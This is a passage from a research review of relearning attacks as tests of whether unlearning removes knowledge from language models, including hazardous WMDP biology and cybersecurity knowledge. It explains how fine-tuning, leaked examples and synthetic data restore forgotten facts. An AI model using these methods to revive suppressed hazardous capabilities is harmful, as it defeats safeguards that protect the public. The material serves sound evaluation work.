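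Keyword filtering is imprecise. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much rather than too little, so the filtered model may also lack harmless biology that an unlearned model is supposed to keep. That background could help an unlearned model learn the hazardous material faster, even if unlearning had removed all of the hazardous material. A difference in speed between the two models is therefore weaker evidence that hazardous knowledge survived unlearning than recovery from unrelated text is.

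Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, show how much the choice of filter matters. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They filtered the training data in three ways:

- Document filtering drops whole documents about medicine.
- Loss masking keeps the medical tokens in view but does not train the model to predict them.
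- Token removal replaces each medical token with a placeholder.

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical papers and counted the tokens each one needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At the largest size, the model with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens as a model unlearned with RMU, the one with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the one with token removal needed 13 times as many. The RMU model started with a much higher loss than the filtered models, but its loss dropped almost immediately, as one would expect if RMU had blocked access to medical knowledge that was still in the weights.

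How much knowledge appears to have survived depends on the model chosen for comparison. The factor of 1.5 would suggest that unlearning worked nearly as well as leaving the documents out, while the factor of 13 suggests that it failed badly. Document filtering misses medical passages in documents about other subjects, so the model trained on the filtered documents had already learned some medicine. Token removal is stricter, but it leaves gaps in the remaining text, which may make medical text harder to learn later.

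Slow relearning does not prove that knowledge is gone. *DETER* (2026) compares filtering alone with active suppression during pretraining, which uses gradient ascent to counter learning of the target subject while the model learns everything else. Models trained with suppression needed more than twice as many tokens to catch up with the unfiltered model as those treated with filtering alone or RMU. A model that learns more slowly than one without the knowledge has acquired some resistance to learning. That resistance is useful in a safeguard, but it gives the evaluator no further evidence about what the model knows.

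### Equal settings can have unequal effects

Two models that give identical answers can still respond differently to the same fine-tuning. Attention heads are the components that set how strongly tokens in a text influence one another. In each head, two weight matrices affect the output only through their product. Multiplying one by 8 and dividing the other by 8 therefore leaves every output unchanged but changes the effect of a gradient step.

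The same thing happens with two single weights $q$ and $k$ whose product determines the output. If $g$ is the rate at which the loss rises with the product, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the product by approximately

$$\Delta(qk)\approx-\eta\,g\,(q^2+k^2)$$

With $q=k=1$, the bracket equals 2. With $q=8$ and $k=1/8$, the product is the same but the bracket is about 64, so the step is 32 times as large.

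*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) applies this rescaling to O'Brien and colleagues' models, then fine-tunes them for 293 steps with plain gradient descent. Rescaling by 8 raised the filtered model's final accuracy on held-out WMDP biology questions by 8.7 points. Rescaling by 1/24 lowered the unfiltered model's accuracy by 17.3 points. In both cases, rescaling left the model's knowledge before fine-tuning unchanged.

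Two ordinary training runs probably differ less than these deliberately altered models. Even so, a gap of a few points between an unlearned and a never-trained model is weak evidence if it appears at only one learning rate. Evaluators can reduce the problem by training both models from the same starting weights and comparing them at several learning rates. Rathi and Radford instead gave each model the learning rate at which it caught up fastest. The settings then differ between models, but this avoids treating one model as more resistant just because the learning rate suited it badly.

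### When the never-trained model recovers facts too

In some systems, a model never trained on the forgotten facts can still infer them. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, studied this in knowledge-graph embeddings. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as "Lima, capital of, Peru". An embedding model represents each thing and each type of link as a list of numbers, which it uses to rank possible facts by plausibility. If the graph no longer contains "Lima, located in, South America", the model may still rank that fact highly because of what it learned about Lima and Peru.

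Fazel and colleagues deleted 10 percent of the training facts and retrained a model without them. They then gave the unlearned and retrained models the same further training on true facts, some of them new to the models and none from the forget set. Such updates are routine as a graph grows. The retrained model's ranking of the deleted facts improved too, so its score before the update was no longer a fair reference.

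Their solution is to subtract the retrained model's improvement. Let $R$ be the score on the forgotten facts, $U$ the unlearned model and $N$ the never-trained one, with a prime for each model after the update:

$$\text{leakage}=[R(U')-R(U)]-[R(N')-R(N)]$$

The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which counts 1 for a correct answer ranked first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, averaged over the facts. On FB15k-237, a standard graph with 14,541 entities, the unlearning method GraphDPO initially ranked the deleted facts almost as low as the retrained model did. After the update, its leakage was 0.044, about 76 percent of the difference between the original and retrained models. Another method, ZeroFisher, leaked 0.074. The researchers' own method, which predicts the effect of later training and unlearns against it, leaked 0.022. These figures are averages over seven runs at the most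 damaging of 48 update settings, so an average update would probably cause less leakage.

Leakage measures only what returns during the update, so an evaluator also needs to measure the difference between the models beforehand. Siddiqui and colleagues tested a method that pushes the weights away from the original ones on Imagenette, a data set of larger photographs. Fine-tuning on the retain set lowered the unlearned model's forget-set accuracy from 84.4 to 73.9 percent, and the never-trained model's from 67.5 to 63.5 percent. The unlearned model still scored 10 points above the never-trained one, because it had started 17 points above it. The leakage of −6.5 points could therefore wrongly suggest that unlearning had succeeded.

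Inference of this kind is less of a problem with invented people. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) state in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that, ideally, a retrained model does not recover the target facts from harmless fine-tuning data. This is realistic for the names of TOFU's fictitious authors, which other facts cannot reveal. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), a model trained only on the retain set reproduced little of the forgotten text even while it was being fine-tuned on a tenth of the forget set. In real subjects such as biology or history, many facts help to predict one another, so the evaluator has to fine-tune the model that was never trained on the forget set too, rather than assume that its score will stay the same.

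### Substitutes for a never-trained model

A developer who applies unlearning to a finished model rarely has a version trained without the forget set. With hazardous knowledge, it may not even be clear what would count as such a version. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that it is hard to draw a line between forbidden and permissible biology, or to find every training example that contributed to a capability.

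A comparison model that was never trained on the unlearned facts is easier to get if those facts are invented and taught by fine-tuning after the main training. TOFU does this with fictional authors. Its comparison model is fine-tuned only on the retained authors, which takes little compute and gives it the same training in the question format. But success at removing facts learned this late is weak evidence that a method can remove knowledge a model picked up from thousands of documents during its main training.

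If the invented facts are also random, the evaluator can calculate the reference score. Someone's randomly assigned birthday is unrelated to anyone else's, so a model never trained on it should do no better than guessing, even after fine-tuning on other people's birthdays. Deeb and Roger's Random Birthdays data set uses this idea. This test is less realistic, however, because random facts lack the connections through which real knowledge might return.

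Small replicas make the full comparison possible for knowledge learned in the main training. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) uses models with 0.1 and 0.3 billion weights, small enough that training a reference model is affordable, and tests whether they relearn Korean or multiplication and division. Conclusions from such models may not hold at larger sizes. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the advantage of filtering over RMU grew with model size, so a small replica could make unlearning look more robust than it would be in the developer's own model.

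Evaluators can also use the filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues released as a test-bed for unlearning research. The evaluator applies an unlearning method to the unfiltered model and uses the filtered one as the reference. This avoids training new models, but it tests the method only on biology and on someone else's model. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50 percent on WMDP's biology questions, so it has less knowledge to remove than a stronger model would.

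An evaluator who has only the unlearned model can still adapt Nelson's control from the memory experiments, which compared old number-noun pairs with newly shuffled ones. The relearning set would contain equal numbers of forgotten facts and new facts of the same kind, and the evaluator would check whether the model learns the forgotten ones faster. This controls for how quickly the model learns in general, including any general resistance to learning that the unlearning method added. The comparison works only if the two groups are otherwise equally hard to learn. This is easy to ensure with shuffled pairs but much harder with real facts, because an invented fact may contradict something the model still knows.

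## Fine-tuning on samples of the forgotten data

The most direct relearning test draws its relearning set from the forget set. Researchers first used this test on image classifiers. Aditya Golatkar and colleagues in 2020, and Ayush Tarun and colleagues in 2021, retrained unlearned classifiers on the forgotten images and measured how long they took to regain their former performance. This relearn time is similar to Ebbinghaus's savings, and it means little unless it is compared with the time a never-trained classifier needs.

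In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied the fine-tuning test to the Who's Harry Potter model, using the first three Harry Potter novels as the relearning set. Their seven other tests included asking questions in other languages, using jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions) and putting the relearning text in the prompt instead of training on it.

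### When the relearning set contains the answers

Hu and colleagues object that these novels contain direct answers to some of the test questions. One question asks for the names of Harry Potter's friends, which a model with no prior knowledge of him could learn from the books. In their own experiments, Hu and colleagues split the forget set so that the names they test for never appear in the part used for relearning.

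Searching the relearning set for exact answers catches only the most obvious leaks, because the text may paraphrase an answer or give enough detail to infer it. Using the same text to fine-tune a model that was never trained on the forgotten data reveals these leaks too.

Including the fine-tuning samples in the test set inflates the overall score. If an evaluator fine-tunes on a tenth of the forget set and accuracy on the whole set rises from 0 to 10 percent, the model may have learned every answer it was shown and recovered nothing else.

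### Recovery by amount and type of data

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify forgetting by whether relearning can undo it. For a performance measure $E$ on a task $T$, with original weights $\theta_0$, unlearned weights $\theta_u$ and relearned weights $\theta_r$, they compute two drops:

$$\Delta_u(T)=E(\theta_0,T)-E(\theta_u,T),\qquad \Delta_r(T)=E(\theta_0,T)-E(\theta_r,T)$$

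Forgetting is reversible if $\Delta_r$ on the forget set is close to zero, and irreversible if it stays large. Forgetting is catastrophic if unlearning also causes a large drop on the retain set. Developers want forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic. Xu and colleagues set no exact thresholds, since these would depend on the method and the task.

Most of their experiments use Yi-6B, a language model with about 6 billion weights, and a forget set of scientific abstracts and computer code. After a single unlearning request, fine-tuning for one pass through the forget set often brought accuracy back to about 77 percent, compared with 78.9 percent originally. They also used gradient ascent to carry out 100 unlearning requests in a row, which reduced the model's accuracy on the forget set to zero. They then varied the amount and source of the relearning data. The table gives accuracy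 on the forget set, in percent.

| Amount of relearning data, relative to the forget set | From the forget set | From the retain set | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

Forgotten data worked far faster than the alternatives, but these scores combine text that the model saw during relearning with text that it did not. A lower limit for the unseen text is still possible. If the relearning set holds a share $f$ of the forget set and overall accuracy is $A$, then even a perfect score on the supplied part leaves the rest with an accuracy of at least

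$$\frac{A-f}{1-f}$$

provided that every part counts equally. In the 10 percent run this gives $(0.673-0.1)/0.9$, or about 64 percent, so most of the recovery was on text that the relearning set left out. At 60 percent the limit falls to 43 percent, and at 100 percent no unseen text remains. Small relearning sets therefore give clearer evidence, even when a source reports only the total.

It is less clear what the model recovered. Gradient ascent had damaged the model far beyond the forget set. In a similar run with a slightly lower learning rate, accuracy on the retain set fell from 65.5 to 6.2 percent, and relearning on the forget set brought it back to 65.0 percent. Much of the effect of fine-tuning was probably to repair the model's general ability to predict text, which would also explain why unrelated data helped. A model can predict many words of a scientific abstract without having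 read it. Xu and colleagues compare their scores with those of the original model, but a comparison with a model never trained on the forget set would show how much of the 78.9 percent depends on that data.

Some relearned models did better than the original. One that had been unlearned with a version of NPO that also protects the retain set reached 83.8 percent accuracy. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning strengthens useful features. A simpler explanation is that the model had just trained on the text used to test it. Fine-tuning the original model on the same text would help decide between these explanations.

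Gradient ascent had reduced the model's accuracy to zero, and only fine-tuning raised it substantially. Paraphrasing the inputs, using a jailbreak prompt, including five examples from the forget set in the prompt, and rounding the weights to 4 bits all left accuracy at 0.03 percent or less. Relearning raised it to 78.2 percent, so testing with prompts alone would have made the forgetting look complete.

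### Forgetting that relearning did not reverse

After 100 unlearning requests by gradient ascent, at five times the learning rate used for the table, the model reached only 2.1 percent accuracy on the forget set even when fine-tuned on all of it. But unlearning had also cut its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 39.6 percent to zero, and the score stayed there after fine-tuning. Relearning failed because unlearning had broken the model, so the failure is not evidence of selective removal.

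Xu and colleagues came closest to selective, lasting forgetting with WAGLE, a technique that restricts unlearning to the most influential weights. In one run, unlearning lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9 to 27.8 percent, and fine-tuning on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5 percent. Accuracy on the retain set fell from 65.5 to 51.4 percent, then rose to 53.5 percent after fine-tuning. In another run, fine-tuning on data from the retain set raised accuracy on the forget set from 37.8 to 46.9 percent.

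Neither relearning set contained forgotten data. A tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance in the main experiments, which used other unlearning methods. Xu and colleagues therefore call the WAGLE result only "seemingly irreversible", and an attacker with a few forgotten examples might still reverse it.

The type of fine-tuning data can also change which unlearning method resists relearning best. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) reports that methods acting on the model's predictions, such as NPO, generally resist relearning better when the data comes from the forgotten subject, while methods that scramble internal activations, such as RMU, are more resistant to fine-tuning on other subjects. A ranking based on forgotten samples may therefore not hold when a customer fine-tunes on other data.

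### Scoring only the answers left out

In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker part of the forget set and tested the model on the rest. The set has 100 questions, 20 on each of five historical subjects: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, the Cod Wars, the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa and the Battle of Talas. The answers are names, dates and places that a model is unlikely to guess. The researchers removed this knowledge from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters using their own unlearning method, JensUn, which trains the model to reply "No idea".

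Another language model grades the answers to many rewordings of each question, and a single correct answer counts as showing that the knowledge is still there. By this standard, the original model answered 76 percent of the questions correctly.

| Questions supplied for relearning | Fine-tuning steps | Left-out questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| 40, covering two subjects | 200 | 3 of 60 |
| 40, covering two subjects | 600 | 8 of 60 |
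| 40, covering two subjects | 1,000 | 9 of 60 |
| 2 on Salem | 1,000 | 0 of 18 |
| 5 on Salem | 1,000 | 1 of 15 |
| 10 on Salem | 1,000 | 1 of 10 |

Nine of 60 is 15 percent, about a fifth of the original model's score. This is good evidence of resistance, but facts about an Icelandic fishing dispute and a volcano may overlap little in the weights, so relearning one could do little to recover the other. The Salem runs avoid this problem but are very small. If the ten left-out questions were a random sample, one correct answer would be compatible with a true recovery rate of up to about 45 percent.

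Singh and colleagues ran this attack only on JensUn, and report scores only on questions left out of the fine-tuning. Scores on the questions used for fine-tuning would confirm that it had worked, and testing a second unlearning method would show whether the attack can succeed at all. In another of their tests, fine-tuning on unrelated facts raised the score of a model unlearned with gradient difference from 2 to 51 percent. Their general procedure can therefore bring answers back, which gives some reassurance that this attack can succeed.

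### Relearning without any real examples

In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) use a synthetic relearning set instead of leaked data. They study image classifiers that have unlearned a whole class, such as airplanes. The evaluator has only the unlearned model and knows which class is missing.

Such a classifier has two parts. A feature extractor turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final layer turns that list into a score for each class. The test works as follows:

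1. Draw lists of random numbers, pass them to the final layer and note which class it assigns to each. Collect an equal number for every retained class.
2. Within each class, keep the examples with the most confident predictions under their assigned labels. Relabel those with the least confident predictions as the missing class.
3. Train only the final layer on these examples, then test the whole classifier on real images.

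A gradient step on the relabelled examples moves the missing class's weights towards their average, $\mu_S$. If real images of that class have average features $\mu_E$, the step increases the missing class's average lead over another class $j$ when

$$\mu_S\cdot\mu_E+r_j>0$$

where $r_j$ is an error term from an approximation in the derivation. As in the two-weight network, the effect depends on how far the two vectors point in the same direction. The condition covers only a single step and does not guarantee that the class will return.

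Dehghani and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one that resets the missing class's weights using five real images. The table gives the average percent accuracy on the forgotten class after each kind of relearning. Before relearning, every average was below 4 percent. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200, of which the researchers tested ten.

| Model | CIFAR-10, made-up data | CIFAR-10, five images | TinyImageNet, made-up data | TinyImageNet, five images |
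|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-trained | 32.7 | 10.5 | 39.4 | 4.2 |
| SCRUB | 33.2 | 1.4 | 35.8 | 59.2 |
| Bad Teacher | 96.2 | 70.9 | 44.2 | 86.2 |
| DELETE | 95.2 | 75.9 | 33.8 | 48.4 |

Even the model that was never trained on the forgotten class learned to recognise about a third of its CIFAR-10 images, although the relearning set contained no examples of the class either. This is probably because classifiers tend to be unsure about images of a class they don't know, so many of these images get the right label once the final layer assigns uncertain cases to the missing class. SCRUB's 33.2 percent is therefore not evidence that knowledge survived. Bad Teacher and DELETE, two other unlearning methods, reached about 95 percent, far above the never-trained model.

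On TinyImageNet, all three unlearned models scored close to the never-trained model when tested with made-up examples. Five real images raised their scores to between 48 and 86 percent, but raised the never-trained model's score to only 4 percent. Real images risk teaching the class anew, but the never-trained model's low score shows that they taught little here. They were therefore more informative than the made-up examples, which missed the difference between the unlearned models and the never-trained one.

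### Measuring the cost of restoring a capability

Leaked answers matter less if the evaluator wants to know how many examples and how much computing power it takes to restore a capability, because someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model on virology papers gets the same capability whether the training revives old knowledge or teaches it again. Fine-tuning on the forgotten data is a demanding test of unlearning. If the unlearned model needs as much training as a model that never saw the data, unlearning has made this attack as difficult as leaving the data out would have. If it needs much less, the developer should not count on unlearning for the same protection.

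The direct test is less useful for private information, because an attacker who already holds a deleted record gains nothing by teaching it back to the model. The danger is that fine-tuning on a few known records might restore others, which an evaluator can detect only by testing the model on deleted records outside the relearning set.

An evaluator can serve both purposes with one run by labelling the target questions before fine-tuning, according to whether the relearning set contains the answer, allows someone to infer it, or does neither. The evaluator should then score each group separately for both the unlearned model and the never-trained model. If the never-trained model starts answering questions in the third group correctly, the labels are wrong or the questions are too easy to guess.

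The forgotten facts used for fine-tuning can still provide evidence of memory if the evaluator mixes in new facts of equal difficulty, as in the adaptation of Nelson's control, and records accuracy every few steps. Higher early accuracy on the forgotten facts is evidence of memory even if both groups end at 100 percent.

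## Fine-tuning on facts that leave out the tested answers

If the relearning set contains the tested answers, an evaluator has to separate what the model remembered from what it has just learned. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid much of this problem by choosing facts that don't help in guessing one another. In their test, retraining on T (RTT), they fine-tune the unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and test it only on the others. They published the test in October 2024 and revised it in February 2025.

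### The test step by step

1. Collect facts that the original model knows and that are independent, which means that nobody could realistically work out one of them from the others and the rest of the training data.
2. Split them at random into two sets, T for training and V for validation.
3. Apply the unlearning method to both sets.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
5. Measure its accuracy on V.

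With random birthdays, for example, the evaluator retrains the model on most people's birth years and asks about the rest. If the model now gets those right, the answers must already have been in its weights.

The test assumes that the unlearning method treated both sets of facts alike. If the method made the model avoid a whole class of questions, fine-tuning the model to answer some of them may stop it from avoiding the rest. Because the two sets are independent, evaluators can also fine-tune for much longer, using hundreds of facts for several passes. In other relearning tests, they have to use little data to avoid giving away the answers. Deeb and Roger prefer this test to measuring relearn time, partly because some unlearning methods are designed to slow fine-tuning down.

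They set the test up as a contest between a developer and an attacker. The attacker has the unlearned weights and T, and wants to recover V. The developer looks for the unlearning method $U$ that leaves the lowest accuracy on V after the best possible attack, averaged over random splits:

$$U^*=\arg\min_U\ \max_{\text{attack}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(T,V)}\left[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{attack}_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\right]$$

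Here $\theta$ stands for the original model's weights. The formula takes the maximum over a set of attacks that includes RTT, so a method that withstands RTT might still fail against another attack.

### A definition of removal

Deeb and Roger define removal by comparing the real world with one where the fact is different. The World Health Organization (WHO) was founded in 1948. Suppose a developer trained a model on text from a world where it was founded in 1949, then made the model unlearn the date. If unlearning removes the fact completely, the final weights in the two worlds differ only through the randomness of training, so nobody could tell from the weights which year was the true one.

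With $Y$ for the correct answer and $U(\theta)$ for the weights after unlearning, the condition is

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If 1948 and 1949 are equally likely beforehand, the mutual information is 1 bit when the weights settle the answer and 0 when they give no clue. The definition applies only to questions that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone with a rough sense of history knows that the WHO is not a million years old, and a model can rule out such answers without having learned the date.

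Calculating this quantity directly would mean training many models in each imagined world, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on V as a stand-in. High accuracy implies high mutual information, while accuracy near chance suggests only that it is probably low. A standard result in information theory, Fano's inequality, makes the difference precise. If a question has four equally likely options and the model answers a share $A$ of such questions correctly, the weights hold on average at least

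$$2-h(A)-(1-A)\log_2 3$$

bits about each answer, where $h(A)=-A\log_2 A-(1-A)\log_2(1-A)$ and 2 bits would settle the answer completely. This assumes that T gives no information about V. The bound is zero at 25 percent accuracy, 0.4 bits at 60 percent and 2 bits at 100 percent. There is no matching upper bound, because a better attack might extract more from the same weights.

### Four sets of facts

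Facts that are independent, already known to the model and similar to what developers want to unlearn are hard to find. Deeb and Roger therefore use four data sets that meet these requirements to different degrees.

| Data set | Facts to forget | How the model learned them | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their years | Main training | Educational web text |
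| MMLU | Exam questions from five of ten subject groups | Main training | The other five groups |
| WMDP-Deduped | WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity, without near-duplicates | Main training | Educational web text |
| Random Birthdays | Random names with random birth years | Fine-tuning before the unlearning | Some MMLU groups |

Each data set has five splits of 157 facts. Four splits form T, with 628 facts, and the fifth is V. In MMLU, each split covers a different group of subjects, so a model might be retrained on four groups and tested on the fifth.

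Deeb and Roger pruned WMDP because many of its questions overlap. For example, two ask, in almost the same words, about the purpose of one program in a car's software, and others use a common template to test a single skill. They removed the template questions by keyword and the near-duplicates by a numerical measure of similarity. They set the similarity threshold so strictly that only 785 of 3,260 questions remained, although most of the dropped questions were probably not duplicates.

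### Recovery of pretrained facts

Most of the experiments use Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and random incorrect answers. The last trains the model on sentences that state each wrong option as if it were true. The unlearning data are plain sentences that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote from the questions and answers, while the retraining and the test use multiple-choice questions. A method therefore has to affect the model's knowledge of a fact and not only its response to one format.

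For the main results, Deeb and Roger unlearned only as strongly as they could without lowering accuracy on retained material by more than 5 percent. They then retrained each model on T for six passes at each of six learning rates and kept the best accuracy on V, averaged over two choices of V. The original model received the same retraining, which gives the recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on V of the unlearned model after RTT}}{\text{accuracy on V of the original model after RTT}}$$

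If the original model scores 70 percent after retraining and the unlearned model scores 63 percent, the recovery rate is 90 percent. A model that only guesses scores 25 percent on four-option questions, so its recovery rate is above zero.

For the three data sets the model had learned in its main training, recovery rates were at least 88 percent with every method. RMU and gradient difference had clearly lowered accuracy before the retraining. Random incorrect answers had lowered it less, so part of that method's high rate reflects weak unlearning rather than recovery.

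Deeb and Roger tested whether the methods failed because they also had to protect other knowledge. They made RMU stronger on Years until accuracy on retained material fell to 25 percent. This left the model useless, yet retraining still brought accuracy on V back to a high level. Retraining often worked even when the unlearning had no retain loss. It also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released with WMDP.

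### Random birthdays

On Random Birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and random incorrect answers had rates below 35 percent. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes facts learned that way easier to remove. They warn that tests on such facts may overestimate how well unlearning works, but they tried only one data set of this kind. Newer studies have examined the question further.

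The first version of Deeb and Roger's paper also reported recovery here. After a reviewer asked about repeated names, they found that a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays. When they replaced the duplicates with new names, most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three methods. Each repeated name had linked one birthday to another in data that was supposed to be random, and the test is meant to exclude such links.

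To check that birthdays in T don't help with those in V, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen any of them. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2 percent, slightly above the 25 percent expected from guessing. But this was the highest score from a search over settings, and the best of many guessing runs will usually be above average. With two sets of 157 questions, random error alone can move a score by about 5.5 points. The unlearned models' scores on V count as evidence of memory only if they are well above 31 percent.

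### Knowledge hidden person by person

RTT might fail if a model hides each fact separately, because training on some questions would then not affect its answers to the others. To test this, Deeb and Roger taught a model the random birthdays with the second half of its layers frozen, until it answered 98 percent correctly. They then used gradient difference on only the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays. The first half, which contained the birthdays, was frozen during this step, so the knowledge was certain to remain in the weights.

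The retain set consisted of other random people's birthdays, so the model had to learn whose birthdays to conceal and could not pass by refusing all questions about birthdays. Training it took many attempts, and the best model answered 35 percent of the questions about the people it should forget and 82 percent of those about the people it should remember. RTT quickly raised the 35 percent to 83 percent. By the bound given earlier, the answers before retraining prove only that the weights contain at least 0.04 bits of information per birthday, while the answers after it prove at least 1.07 bits.

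Deeb and Roger also tried RTT on a model protected with RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material to make fine-tuning harder. When they searched more widely over learning rates and numbers of passes, the protected model reached the same accuracy after fine-tuning as the original one, a result they could have missed with a single setting.

These experiments do not cover every way of hiding facts. In the person-by-person model, every fact was hidden in the same half of the network, and Deeb and Roger expect that RTT could fail if a method hid each fact in a separate part, such as a different layer. They also acknowledge that the test cannot assess capabilities. Nobody can divide the ability to write code into hundreds of independent pieces, because learning some of it always helps with the rest. A developer who wants to remove a skill needs a different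 test, such as measuring how much training it takes to restore the skill.

### How later studies have used the test

Other researchers have adopted the test and its data, often with a different score. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) uses Random Birthdays and defines recovery as accuracy after RTT minus accuracy after unlearning. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, report the same difference alongside the final accuracy. They use Years and the two subjects of WMDP-Deduped, after some further filtering, with 80 percent of the facts in T. The table gives their results, in percent accuracy, for RMU on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights.

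| Facts | Original model | After RMU | After RTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| WMDP biology | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| Years | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 |

RMU lowered scores on the full MMLU exam from 65.1 percent to between 45.5 and 56.8 percent here, more general damage than Deeb and Roger allowed in their main experiments. Even so, retraining restored accuracy on Years to about 94 percent of the original model's. This figure is not quite a recovery rate, because the original model in the table was not retrained. The most resistant combination of methods that Xiao and colleagues tried reached only 30.9 percent on Years after RTT, so the test can distinguish between methods as well as show that the older ones fail.

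The difference score can rank two methods in the wrong order. On the cybersecurity questions, RTT raised accuracy from 31.7 to 43.3 percent after one combination of unlearning methods, a gain of 11.6 points, and from 20.2 to 37.2 percent after another, a gain of 17 points. The second model looks worse by this score, although its accuracy after the attack is lower. It also started below chance, so nearly 5 of its 17 points could come from no longer avoiding the right option. A better measure is final accuracy, compared with that of the original model after the same retraining.

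### Recovering a missing title or name

Unlike Deeb and Roger, Hu and colleagues choose relearning text that is closely related to the left-out answers, and they require the model to produce a missing name rather than choose among options. The model is then very unlikely to guess correctly, particularly if the name is invented.

In their TOFU experiment, Hu and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small language model, forget ten fictitious authors. The relearning set named only one book by each author, and an attack succeeded if the model then supplied another of that author's titles. When asked to complete a list of one author's books, the unlearned model followed "Promise by the Seine" with "Tensor Law". After fine-tuning on text that mentioned only "Promise by the Seine", the model gave the correct title, "Le Petit Sultan". Only exact titles counted, so "The Whispering Heart"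 was not accepted for "The Whisper of Hearts".

The attack succeeded more than 70 percent of the time after shallow unlearning, but less often after deeper unlearning. For a model unlearned for 30 steps, the success rate was 40 percent after 30 steps of relearning, 30 percent after 48 and 20 percent after 60. The same fine-tuning never succeeded on a copy of Phi-1.5 that had not been trained on TOFU, so the relearning set did not supply the titles. The exact percentages are uncertain because the test covered only ten authors, but a model is unlikely to produce an invented title word for word by chance.

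The decline with further relearning probably comes from overfitting, in which a model fits its fine-tuning text too closely. After 48 steps, one model had stopped answering "Le Petit Sultan" and instead answered "Promise by the River Algiers", a variation on the title it had just been trained on. An evaluator who tested it only at the end would have missed the recovery.

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, on the Harry Potter novels and related text, then used the Who's Harry Potter method to make the model unlearn them. They then took one book, deleted every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger", and fine-tuned the model on some of the remaining text. Ten test questions had Hermione Granger as their answer. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily" and the relearned model answered "Hermione Granger".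 The success rate again exceeded 70 percent after shallow unlearning. After much longer relearning, one model answered "Dolores Umbridge", another character in the series.

This experiment is less conclusive than the TOFU experiment. Hu and colleagues list no control for it, and the obvious candidate, Llama 2 before the extra fine-tuning, would be a poor one because its main training almost certainly included text about Hermione. The name must have come from the weights, since the relearning text did not contain it, but nobody can tell whether the model learned it from the novels in the forget set or from the many other texts about them.

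### The pair "Anthony Mark"

To see when such recovery works, Hu and colleagues created a case where they controlled how strongly two words were associated. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on long strings of common first names until it had memorised them. In some strings, they placed "Anthony Mark" at several random positions, so the model learned to follow "Anthony" with "Mark". They then made the model unlearn these strings until it never produced the pair.

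The relearning set contained the same strings cut off at "Anthony", and "Mark" did not appear in it. As fine-tuning lowered the model's loss on "Anthony", the loss on "Mark" fell too. Hu and colleagues then gave the model 100 new prompts, each a shuffled list of names ending in "Anthony", and counted how often "Anthony Mark" appeared in the output.

| Relearning steps | Pair occurred once in the original training | Three times | Five times | Seven times |
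|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

An untouched copy of Llama 2 never produced the pair after the same fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues conclude that relearning works better when the original training connected the relearning text and the missing answer more strongly. They suggest that the usual unlearning losses make each word of a text less likely without breaking the associations between the words. Once the model can produce "Anthony" again, the old association leads it to "Mark".

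The zeros for a single occurrence are harder to interpret. The original model may have been able to produce the pair only after the exact names that preceded it in training, not after a shuffled list. In that case, relearning had little to recover. The original model's score on the same 100 prompts would show whether this was so.

The results for seven occurrences show how much the strength of the attack matters. After seven steps, the pair appeared in 8 percent of the outputs, and an evaluator who stopped there might have judged the unlearning fairly successful. After ten more steps, the pair appeared in every output.

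### From recovered answers to information in the weights

Recovery on V is evidence of surviving knowledge only if a model without that knowledge would not improve in the same way. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this for TOFU in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They turned the benchmark into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly. Phi-1.5 was released before GPT-4 generated TOFU's fictional authors, so the model could not have remembered them and must have learned patterns shared across the questions.

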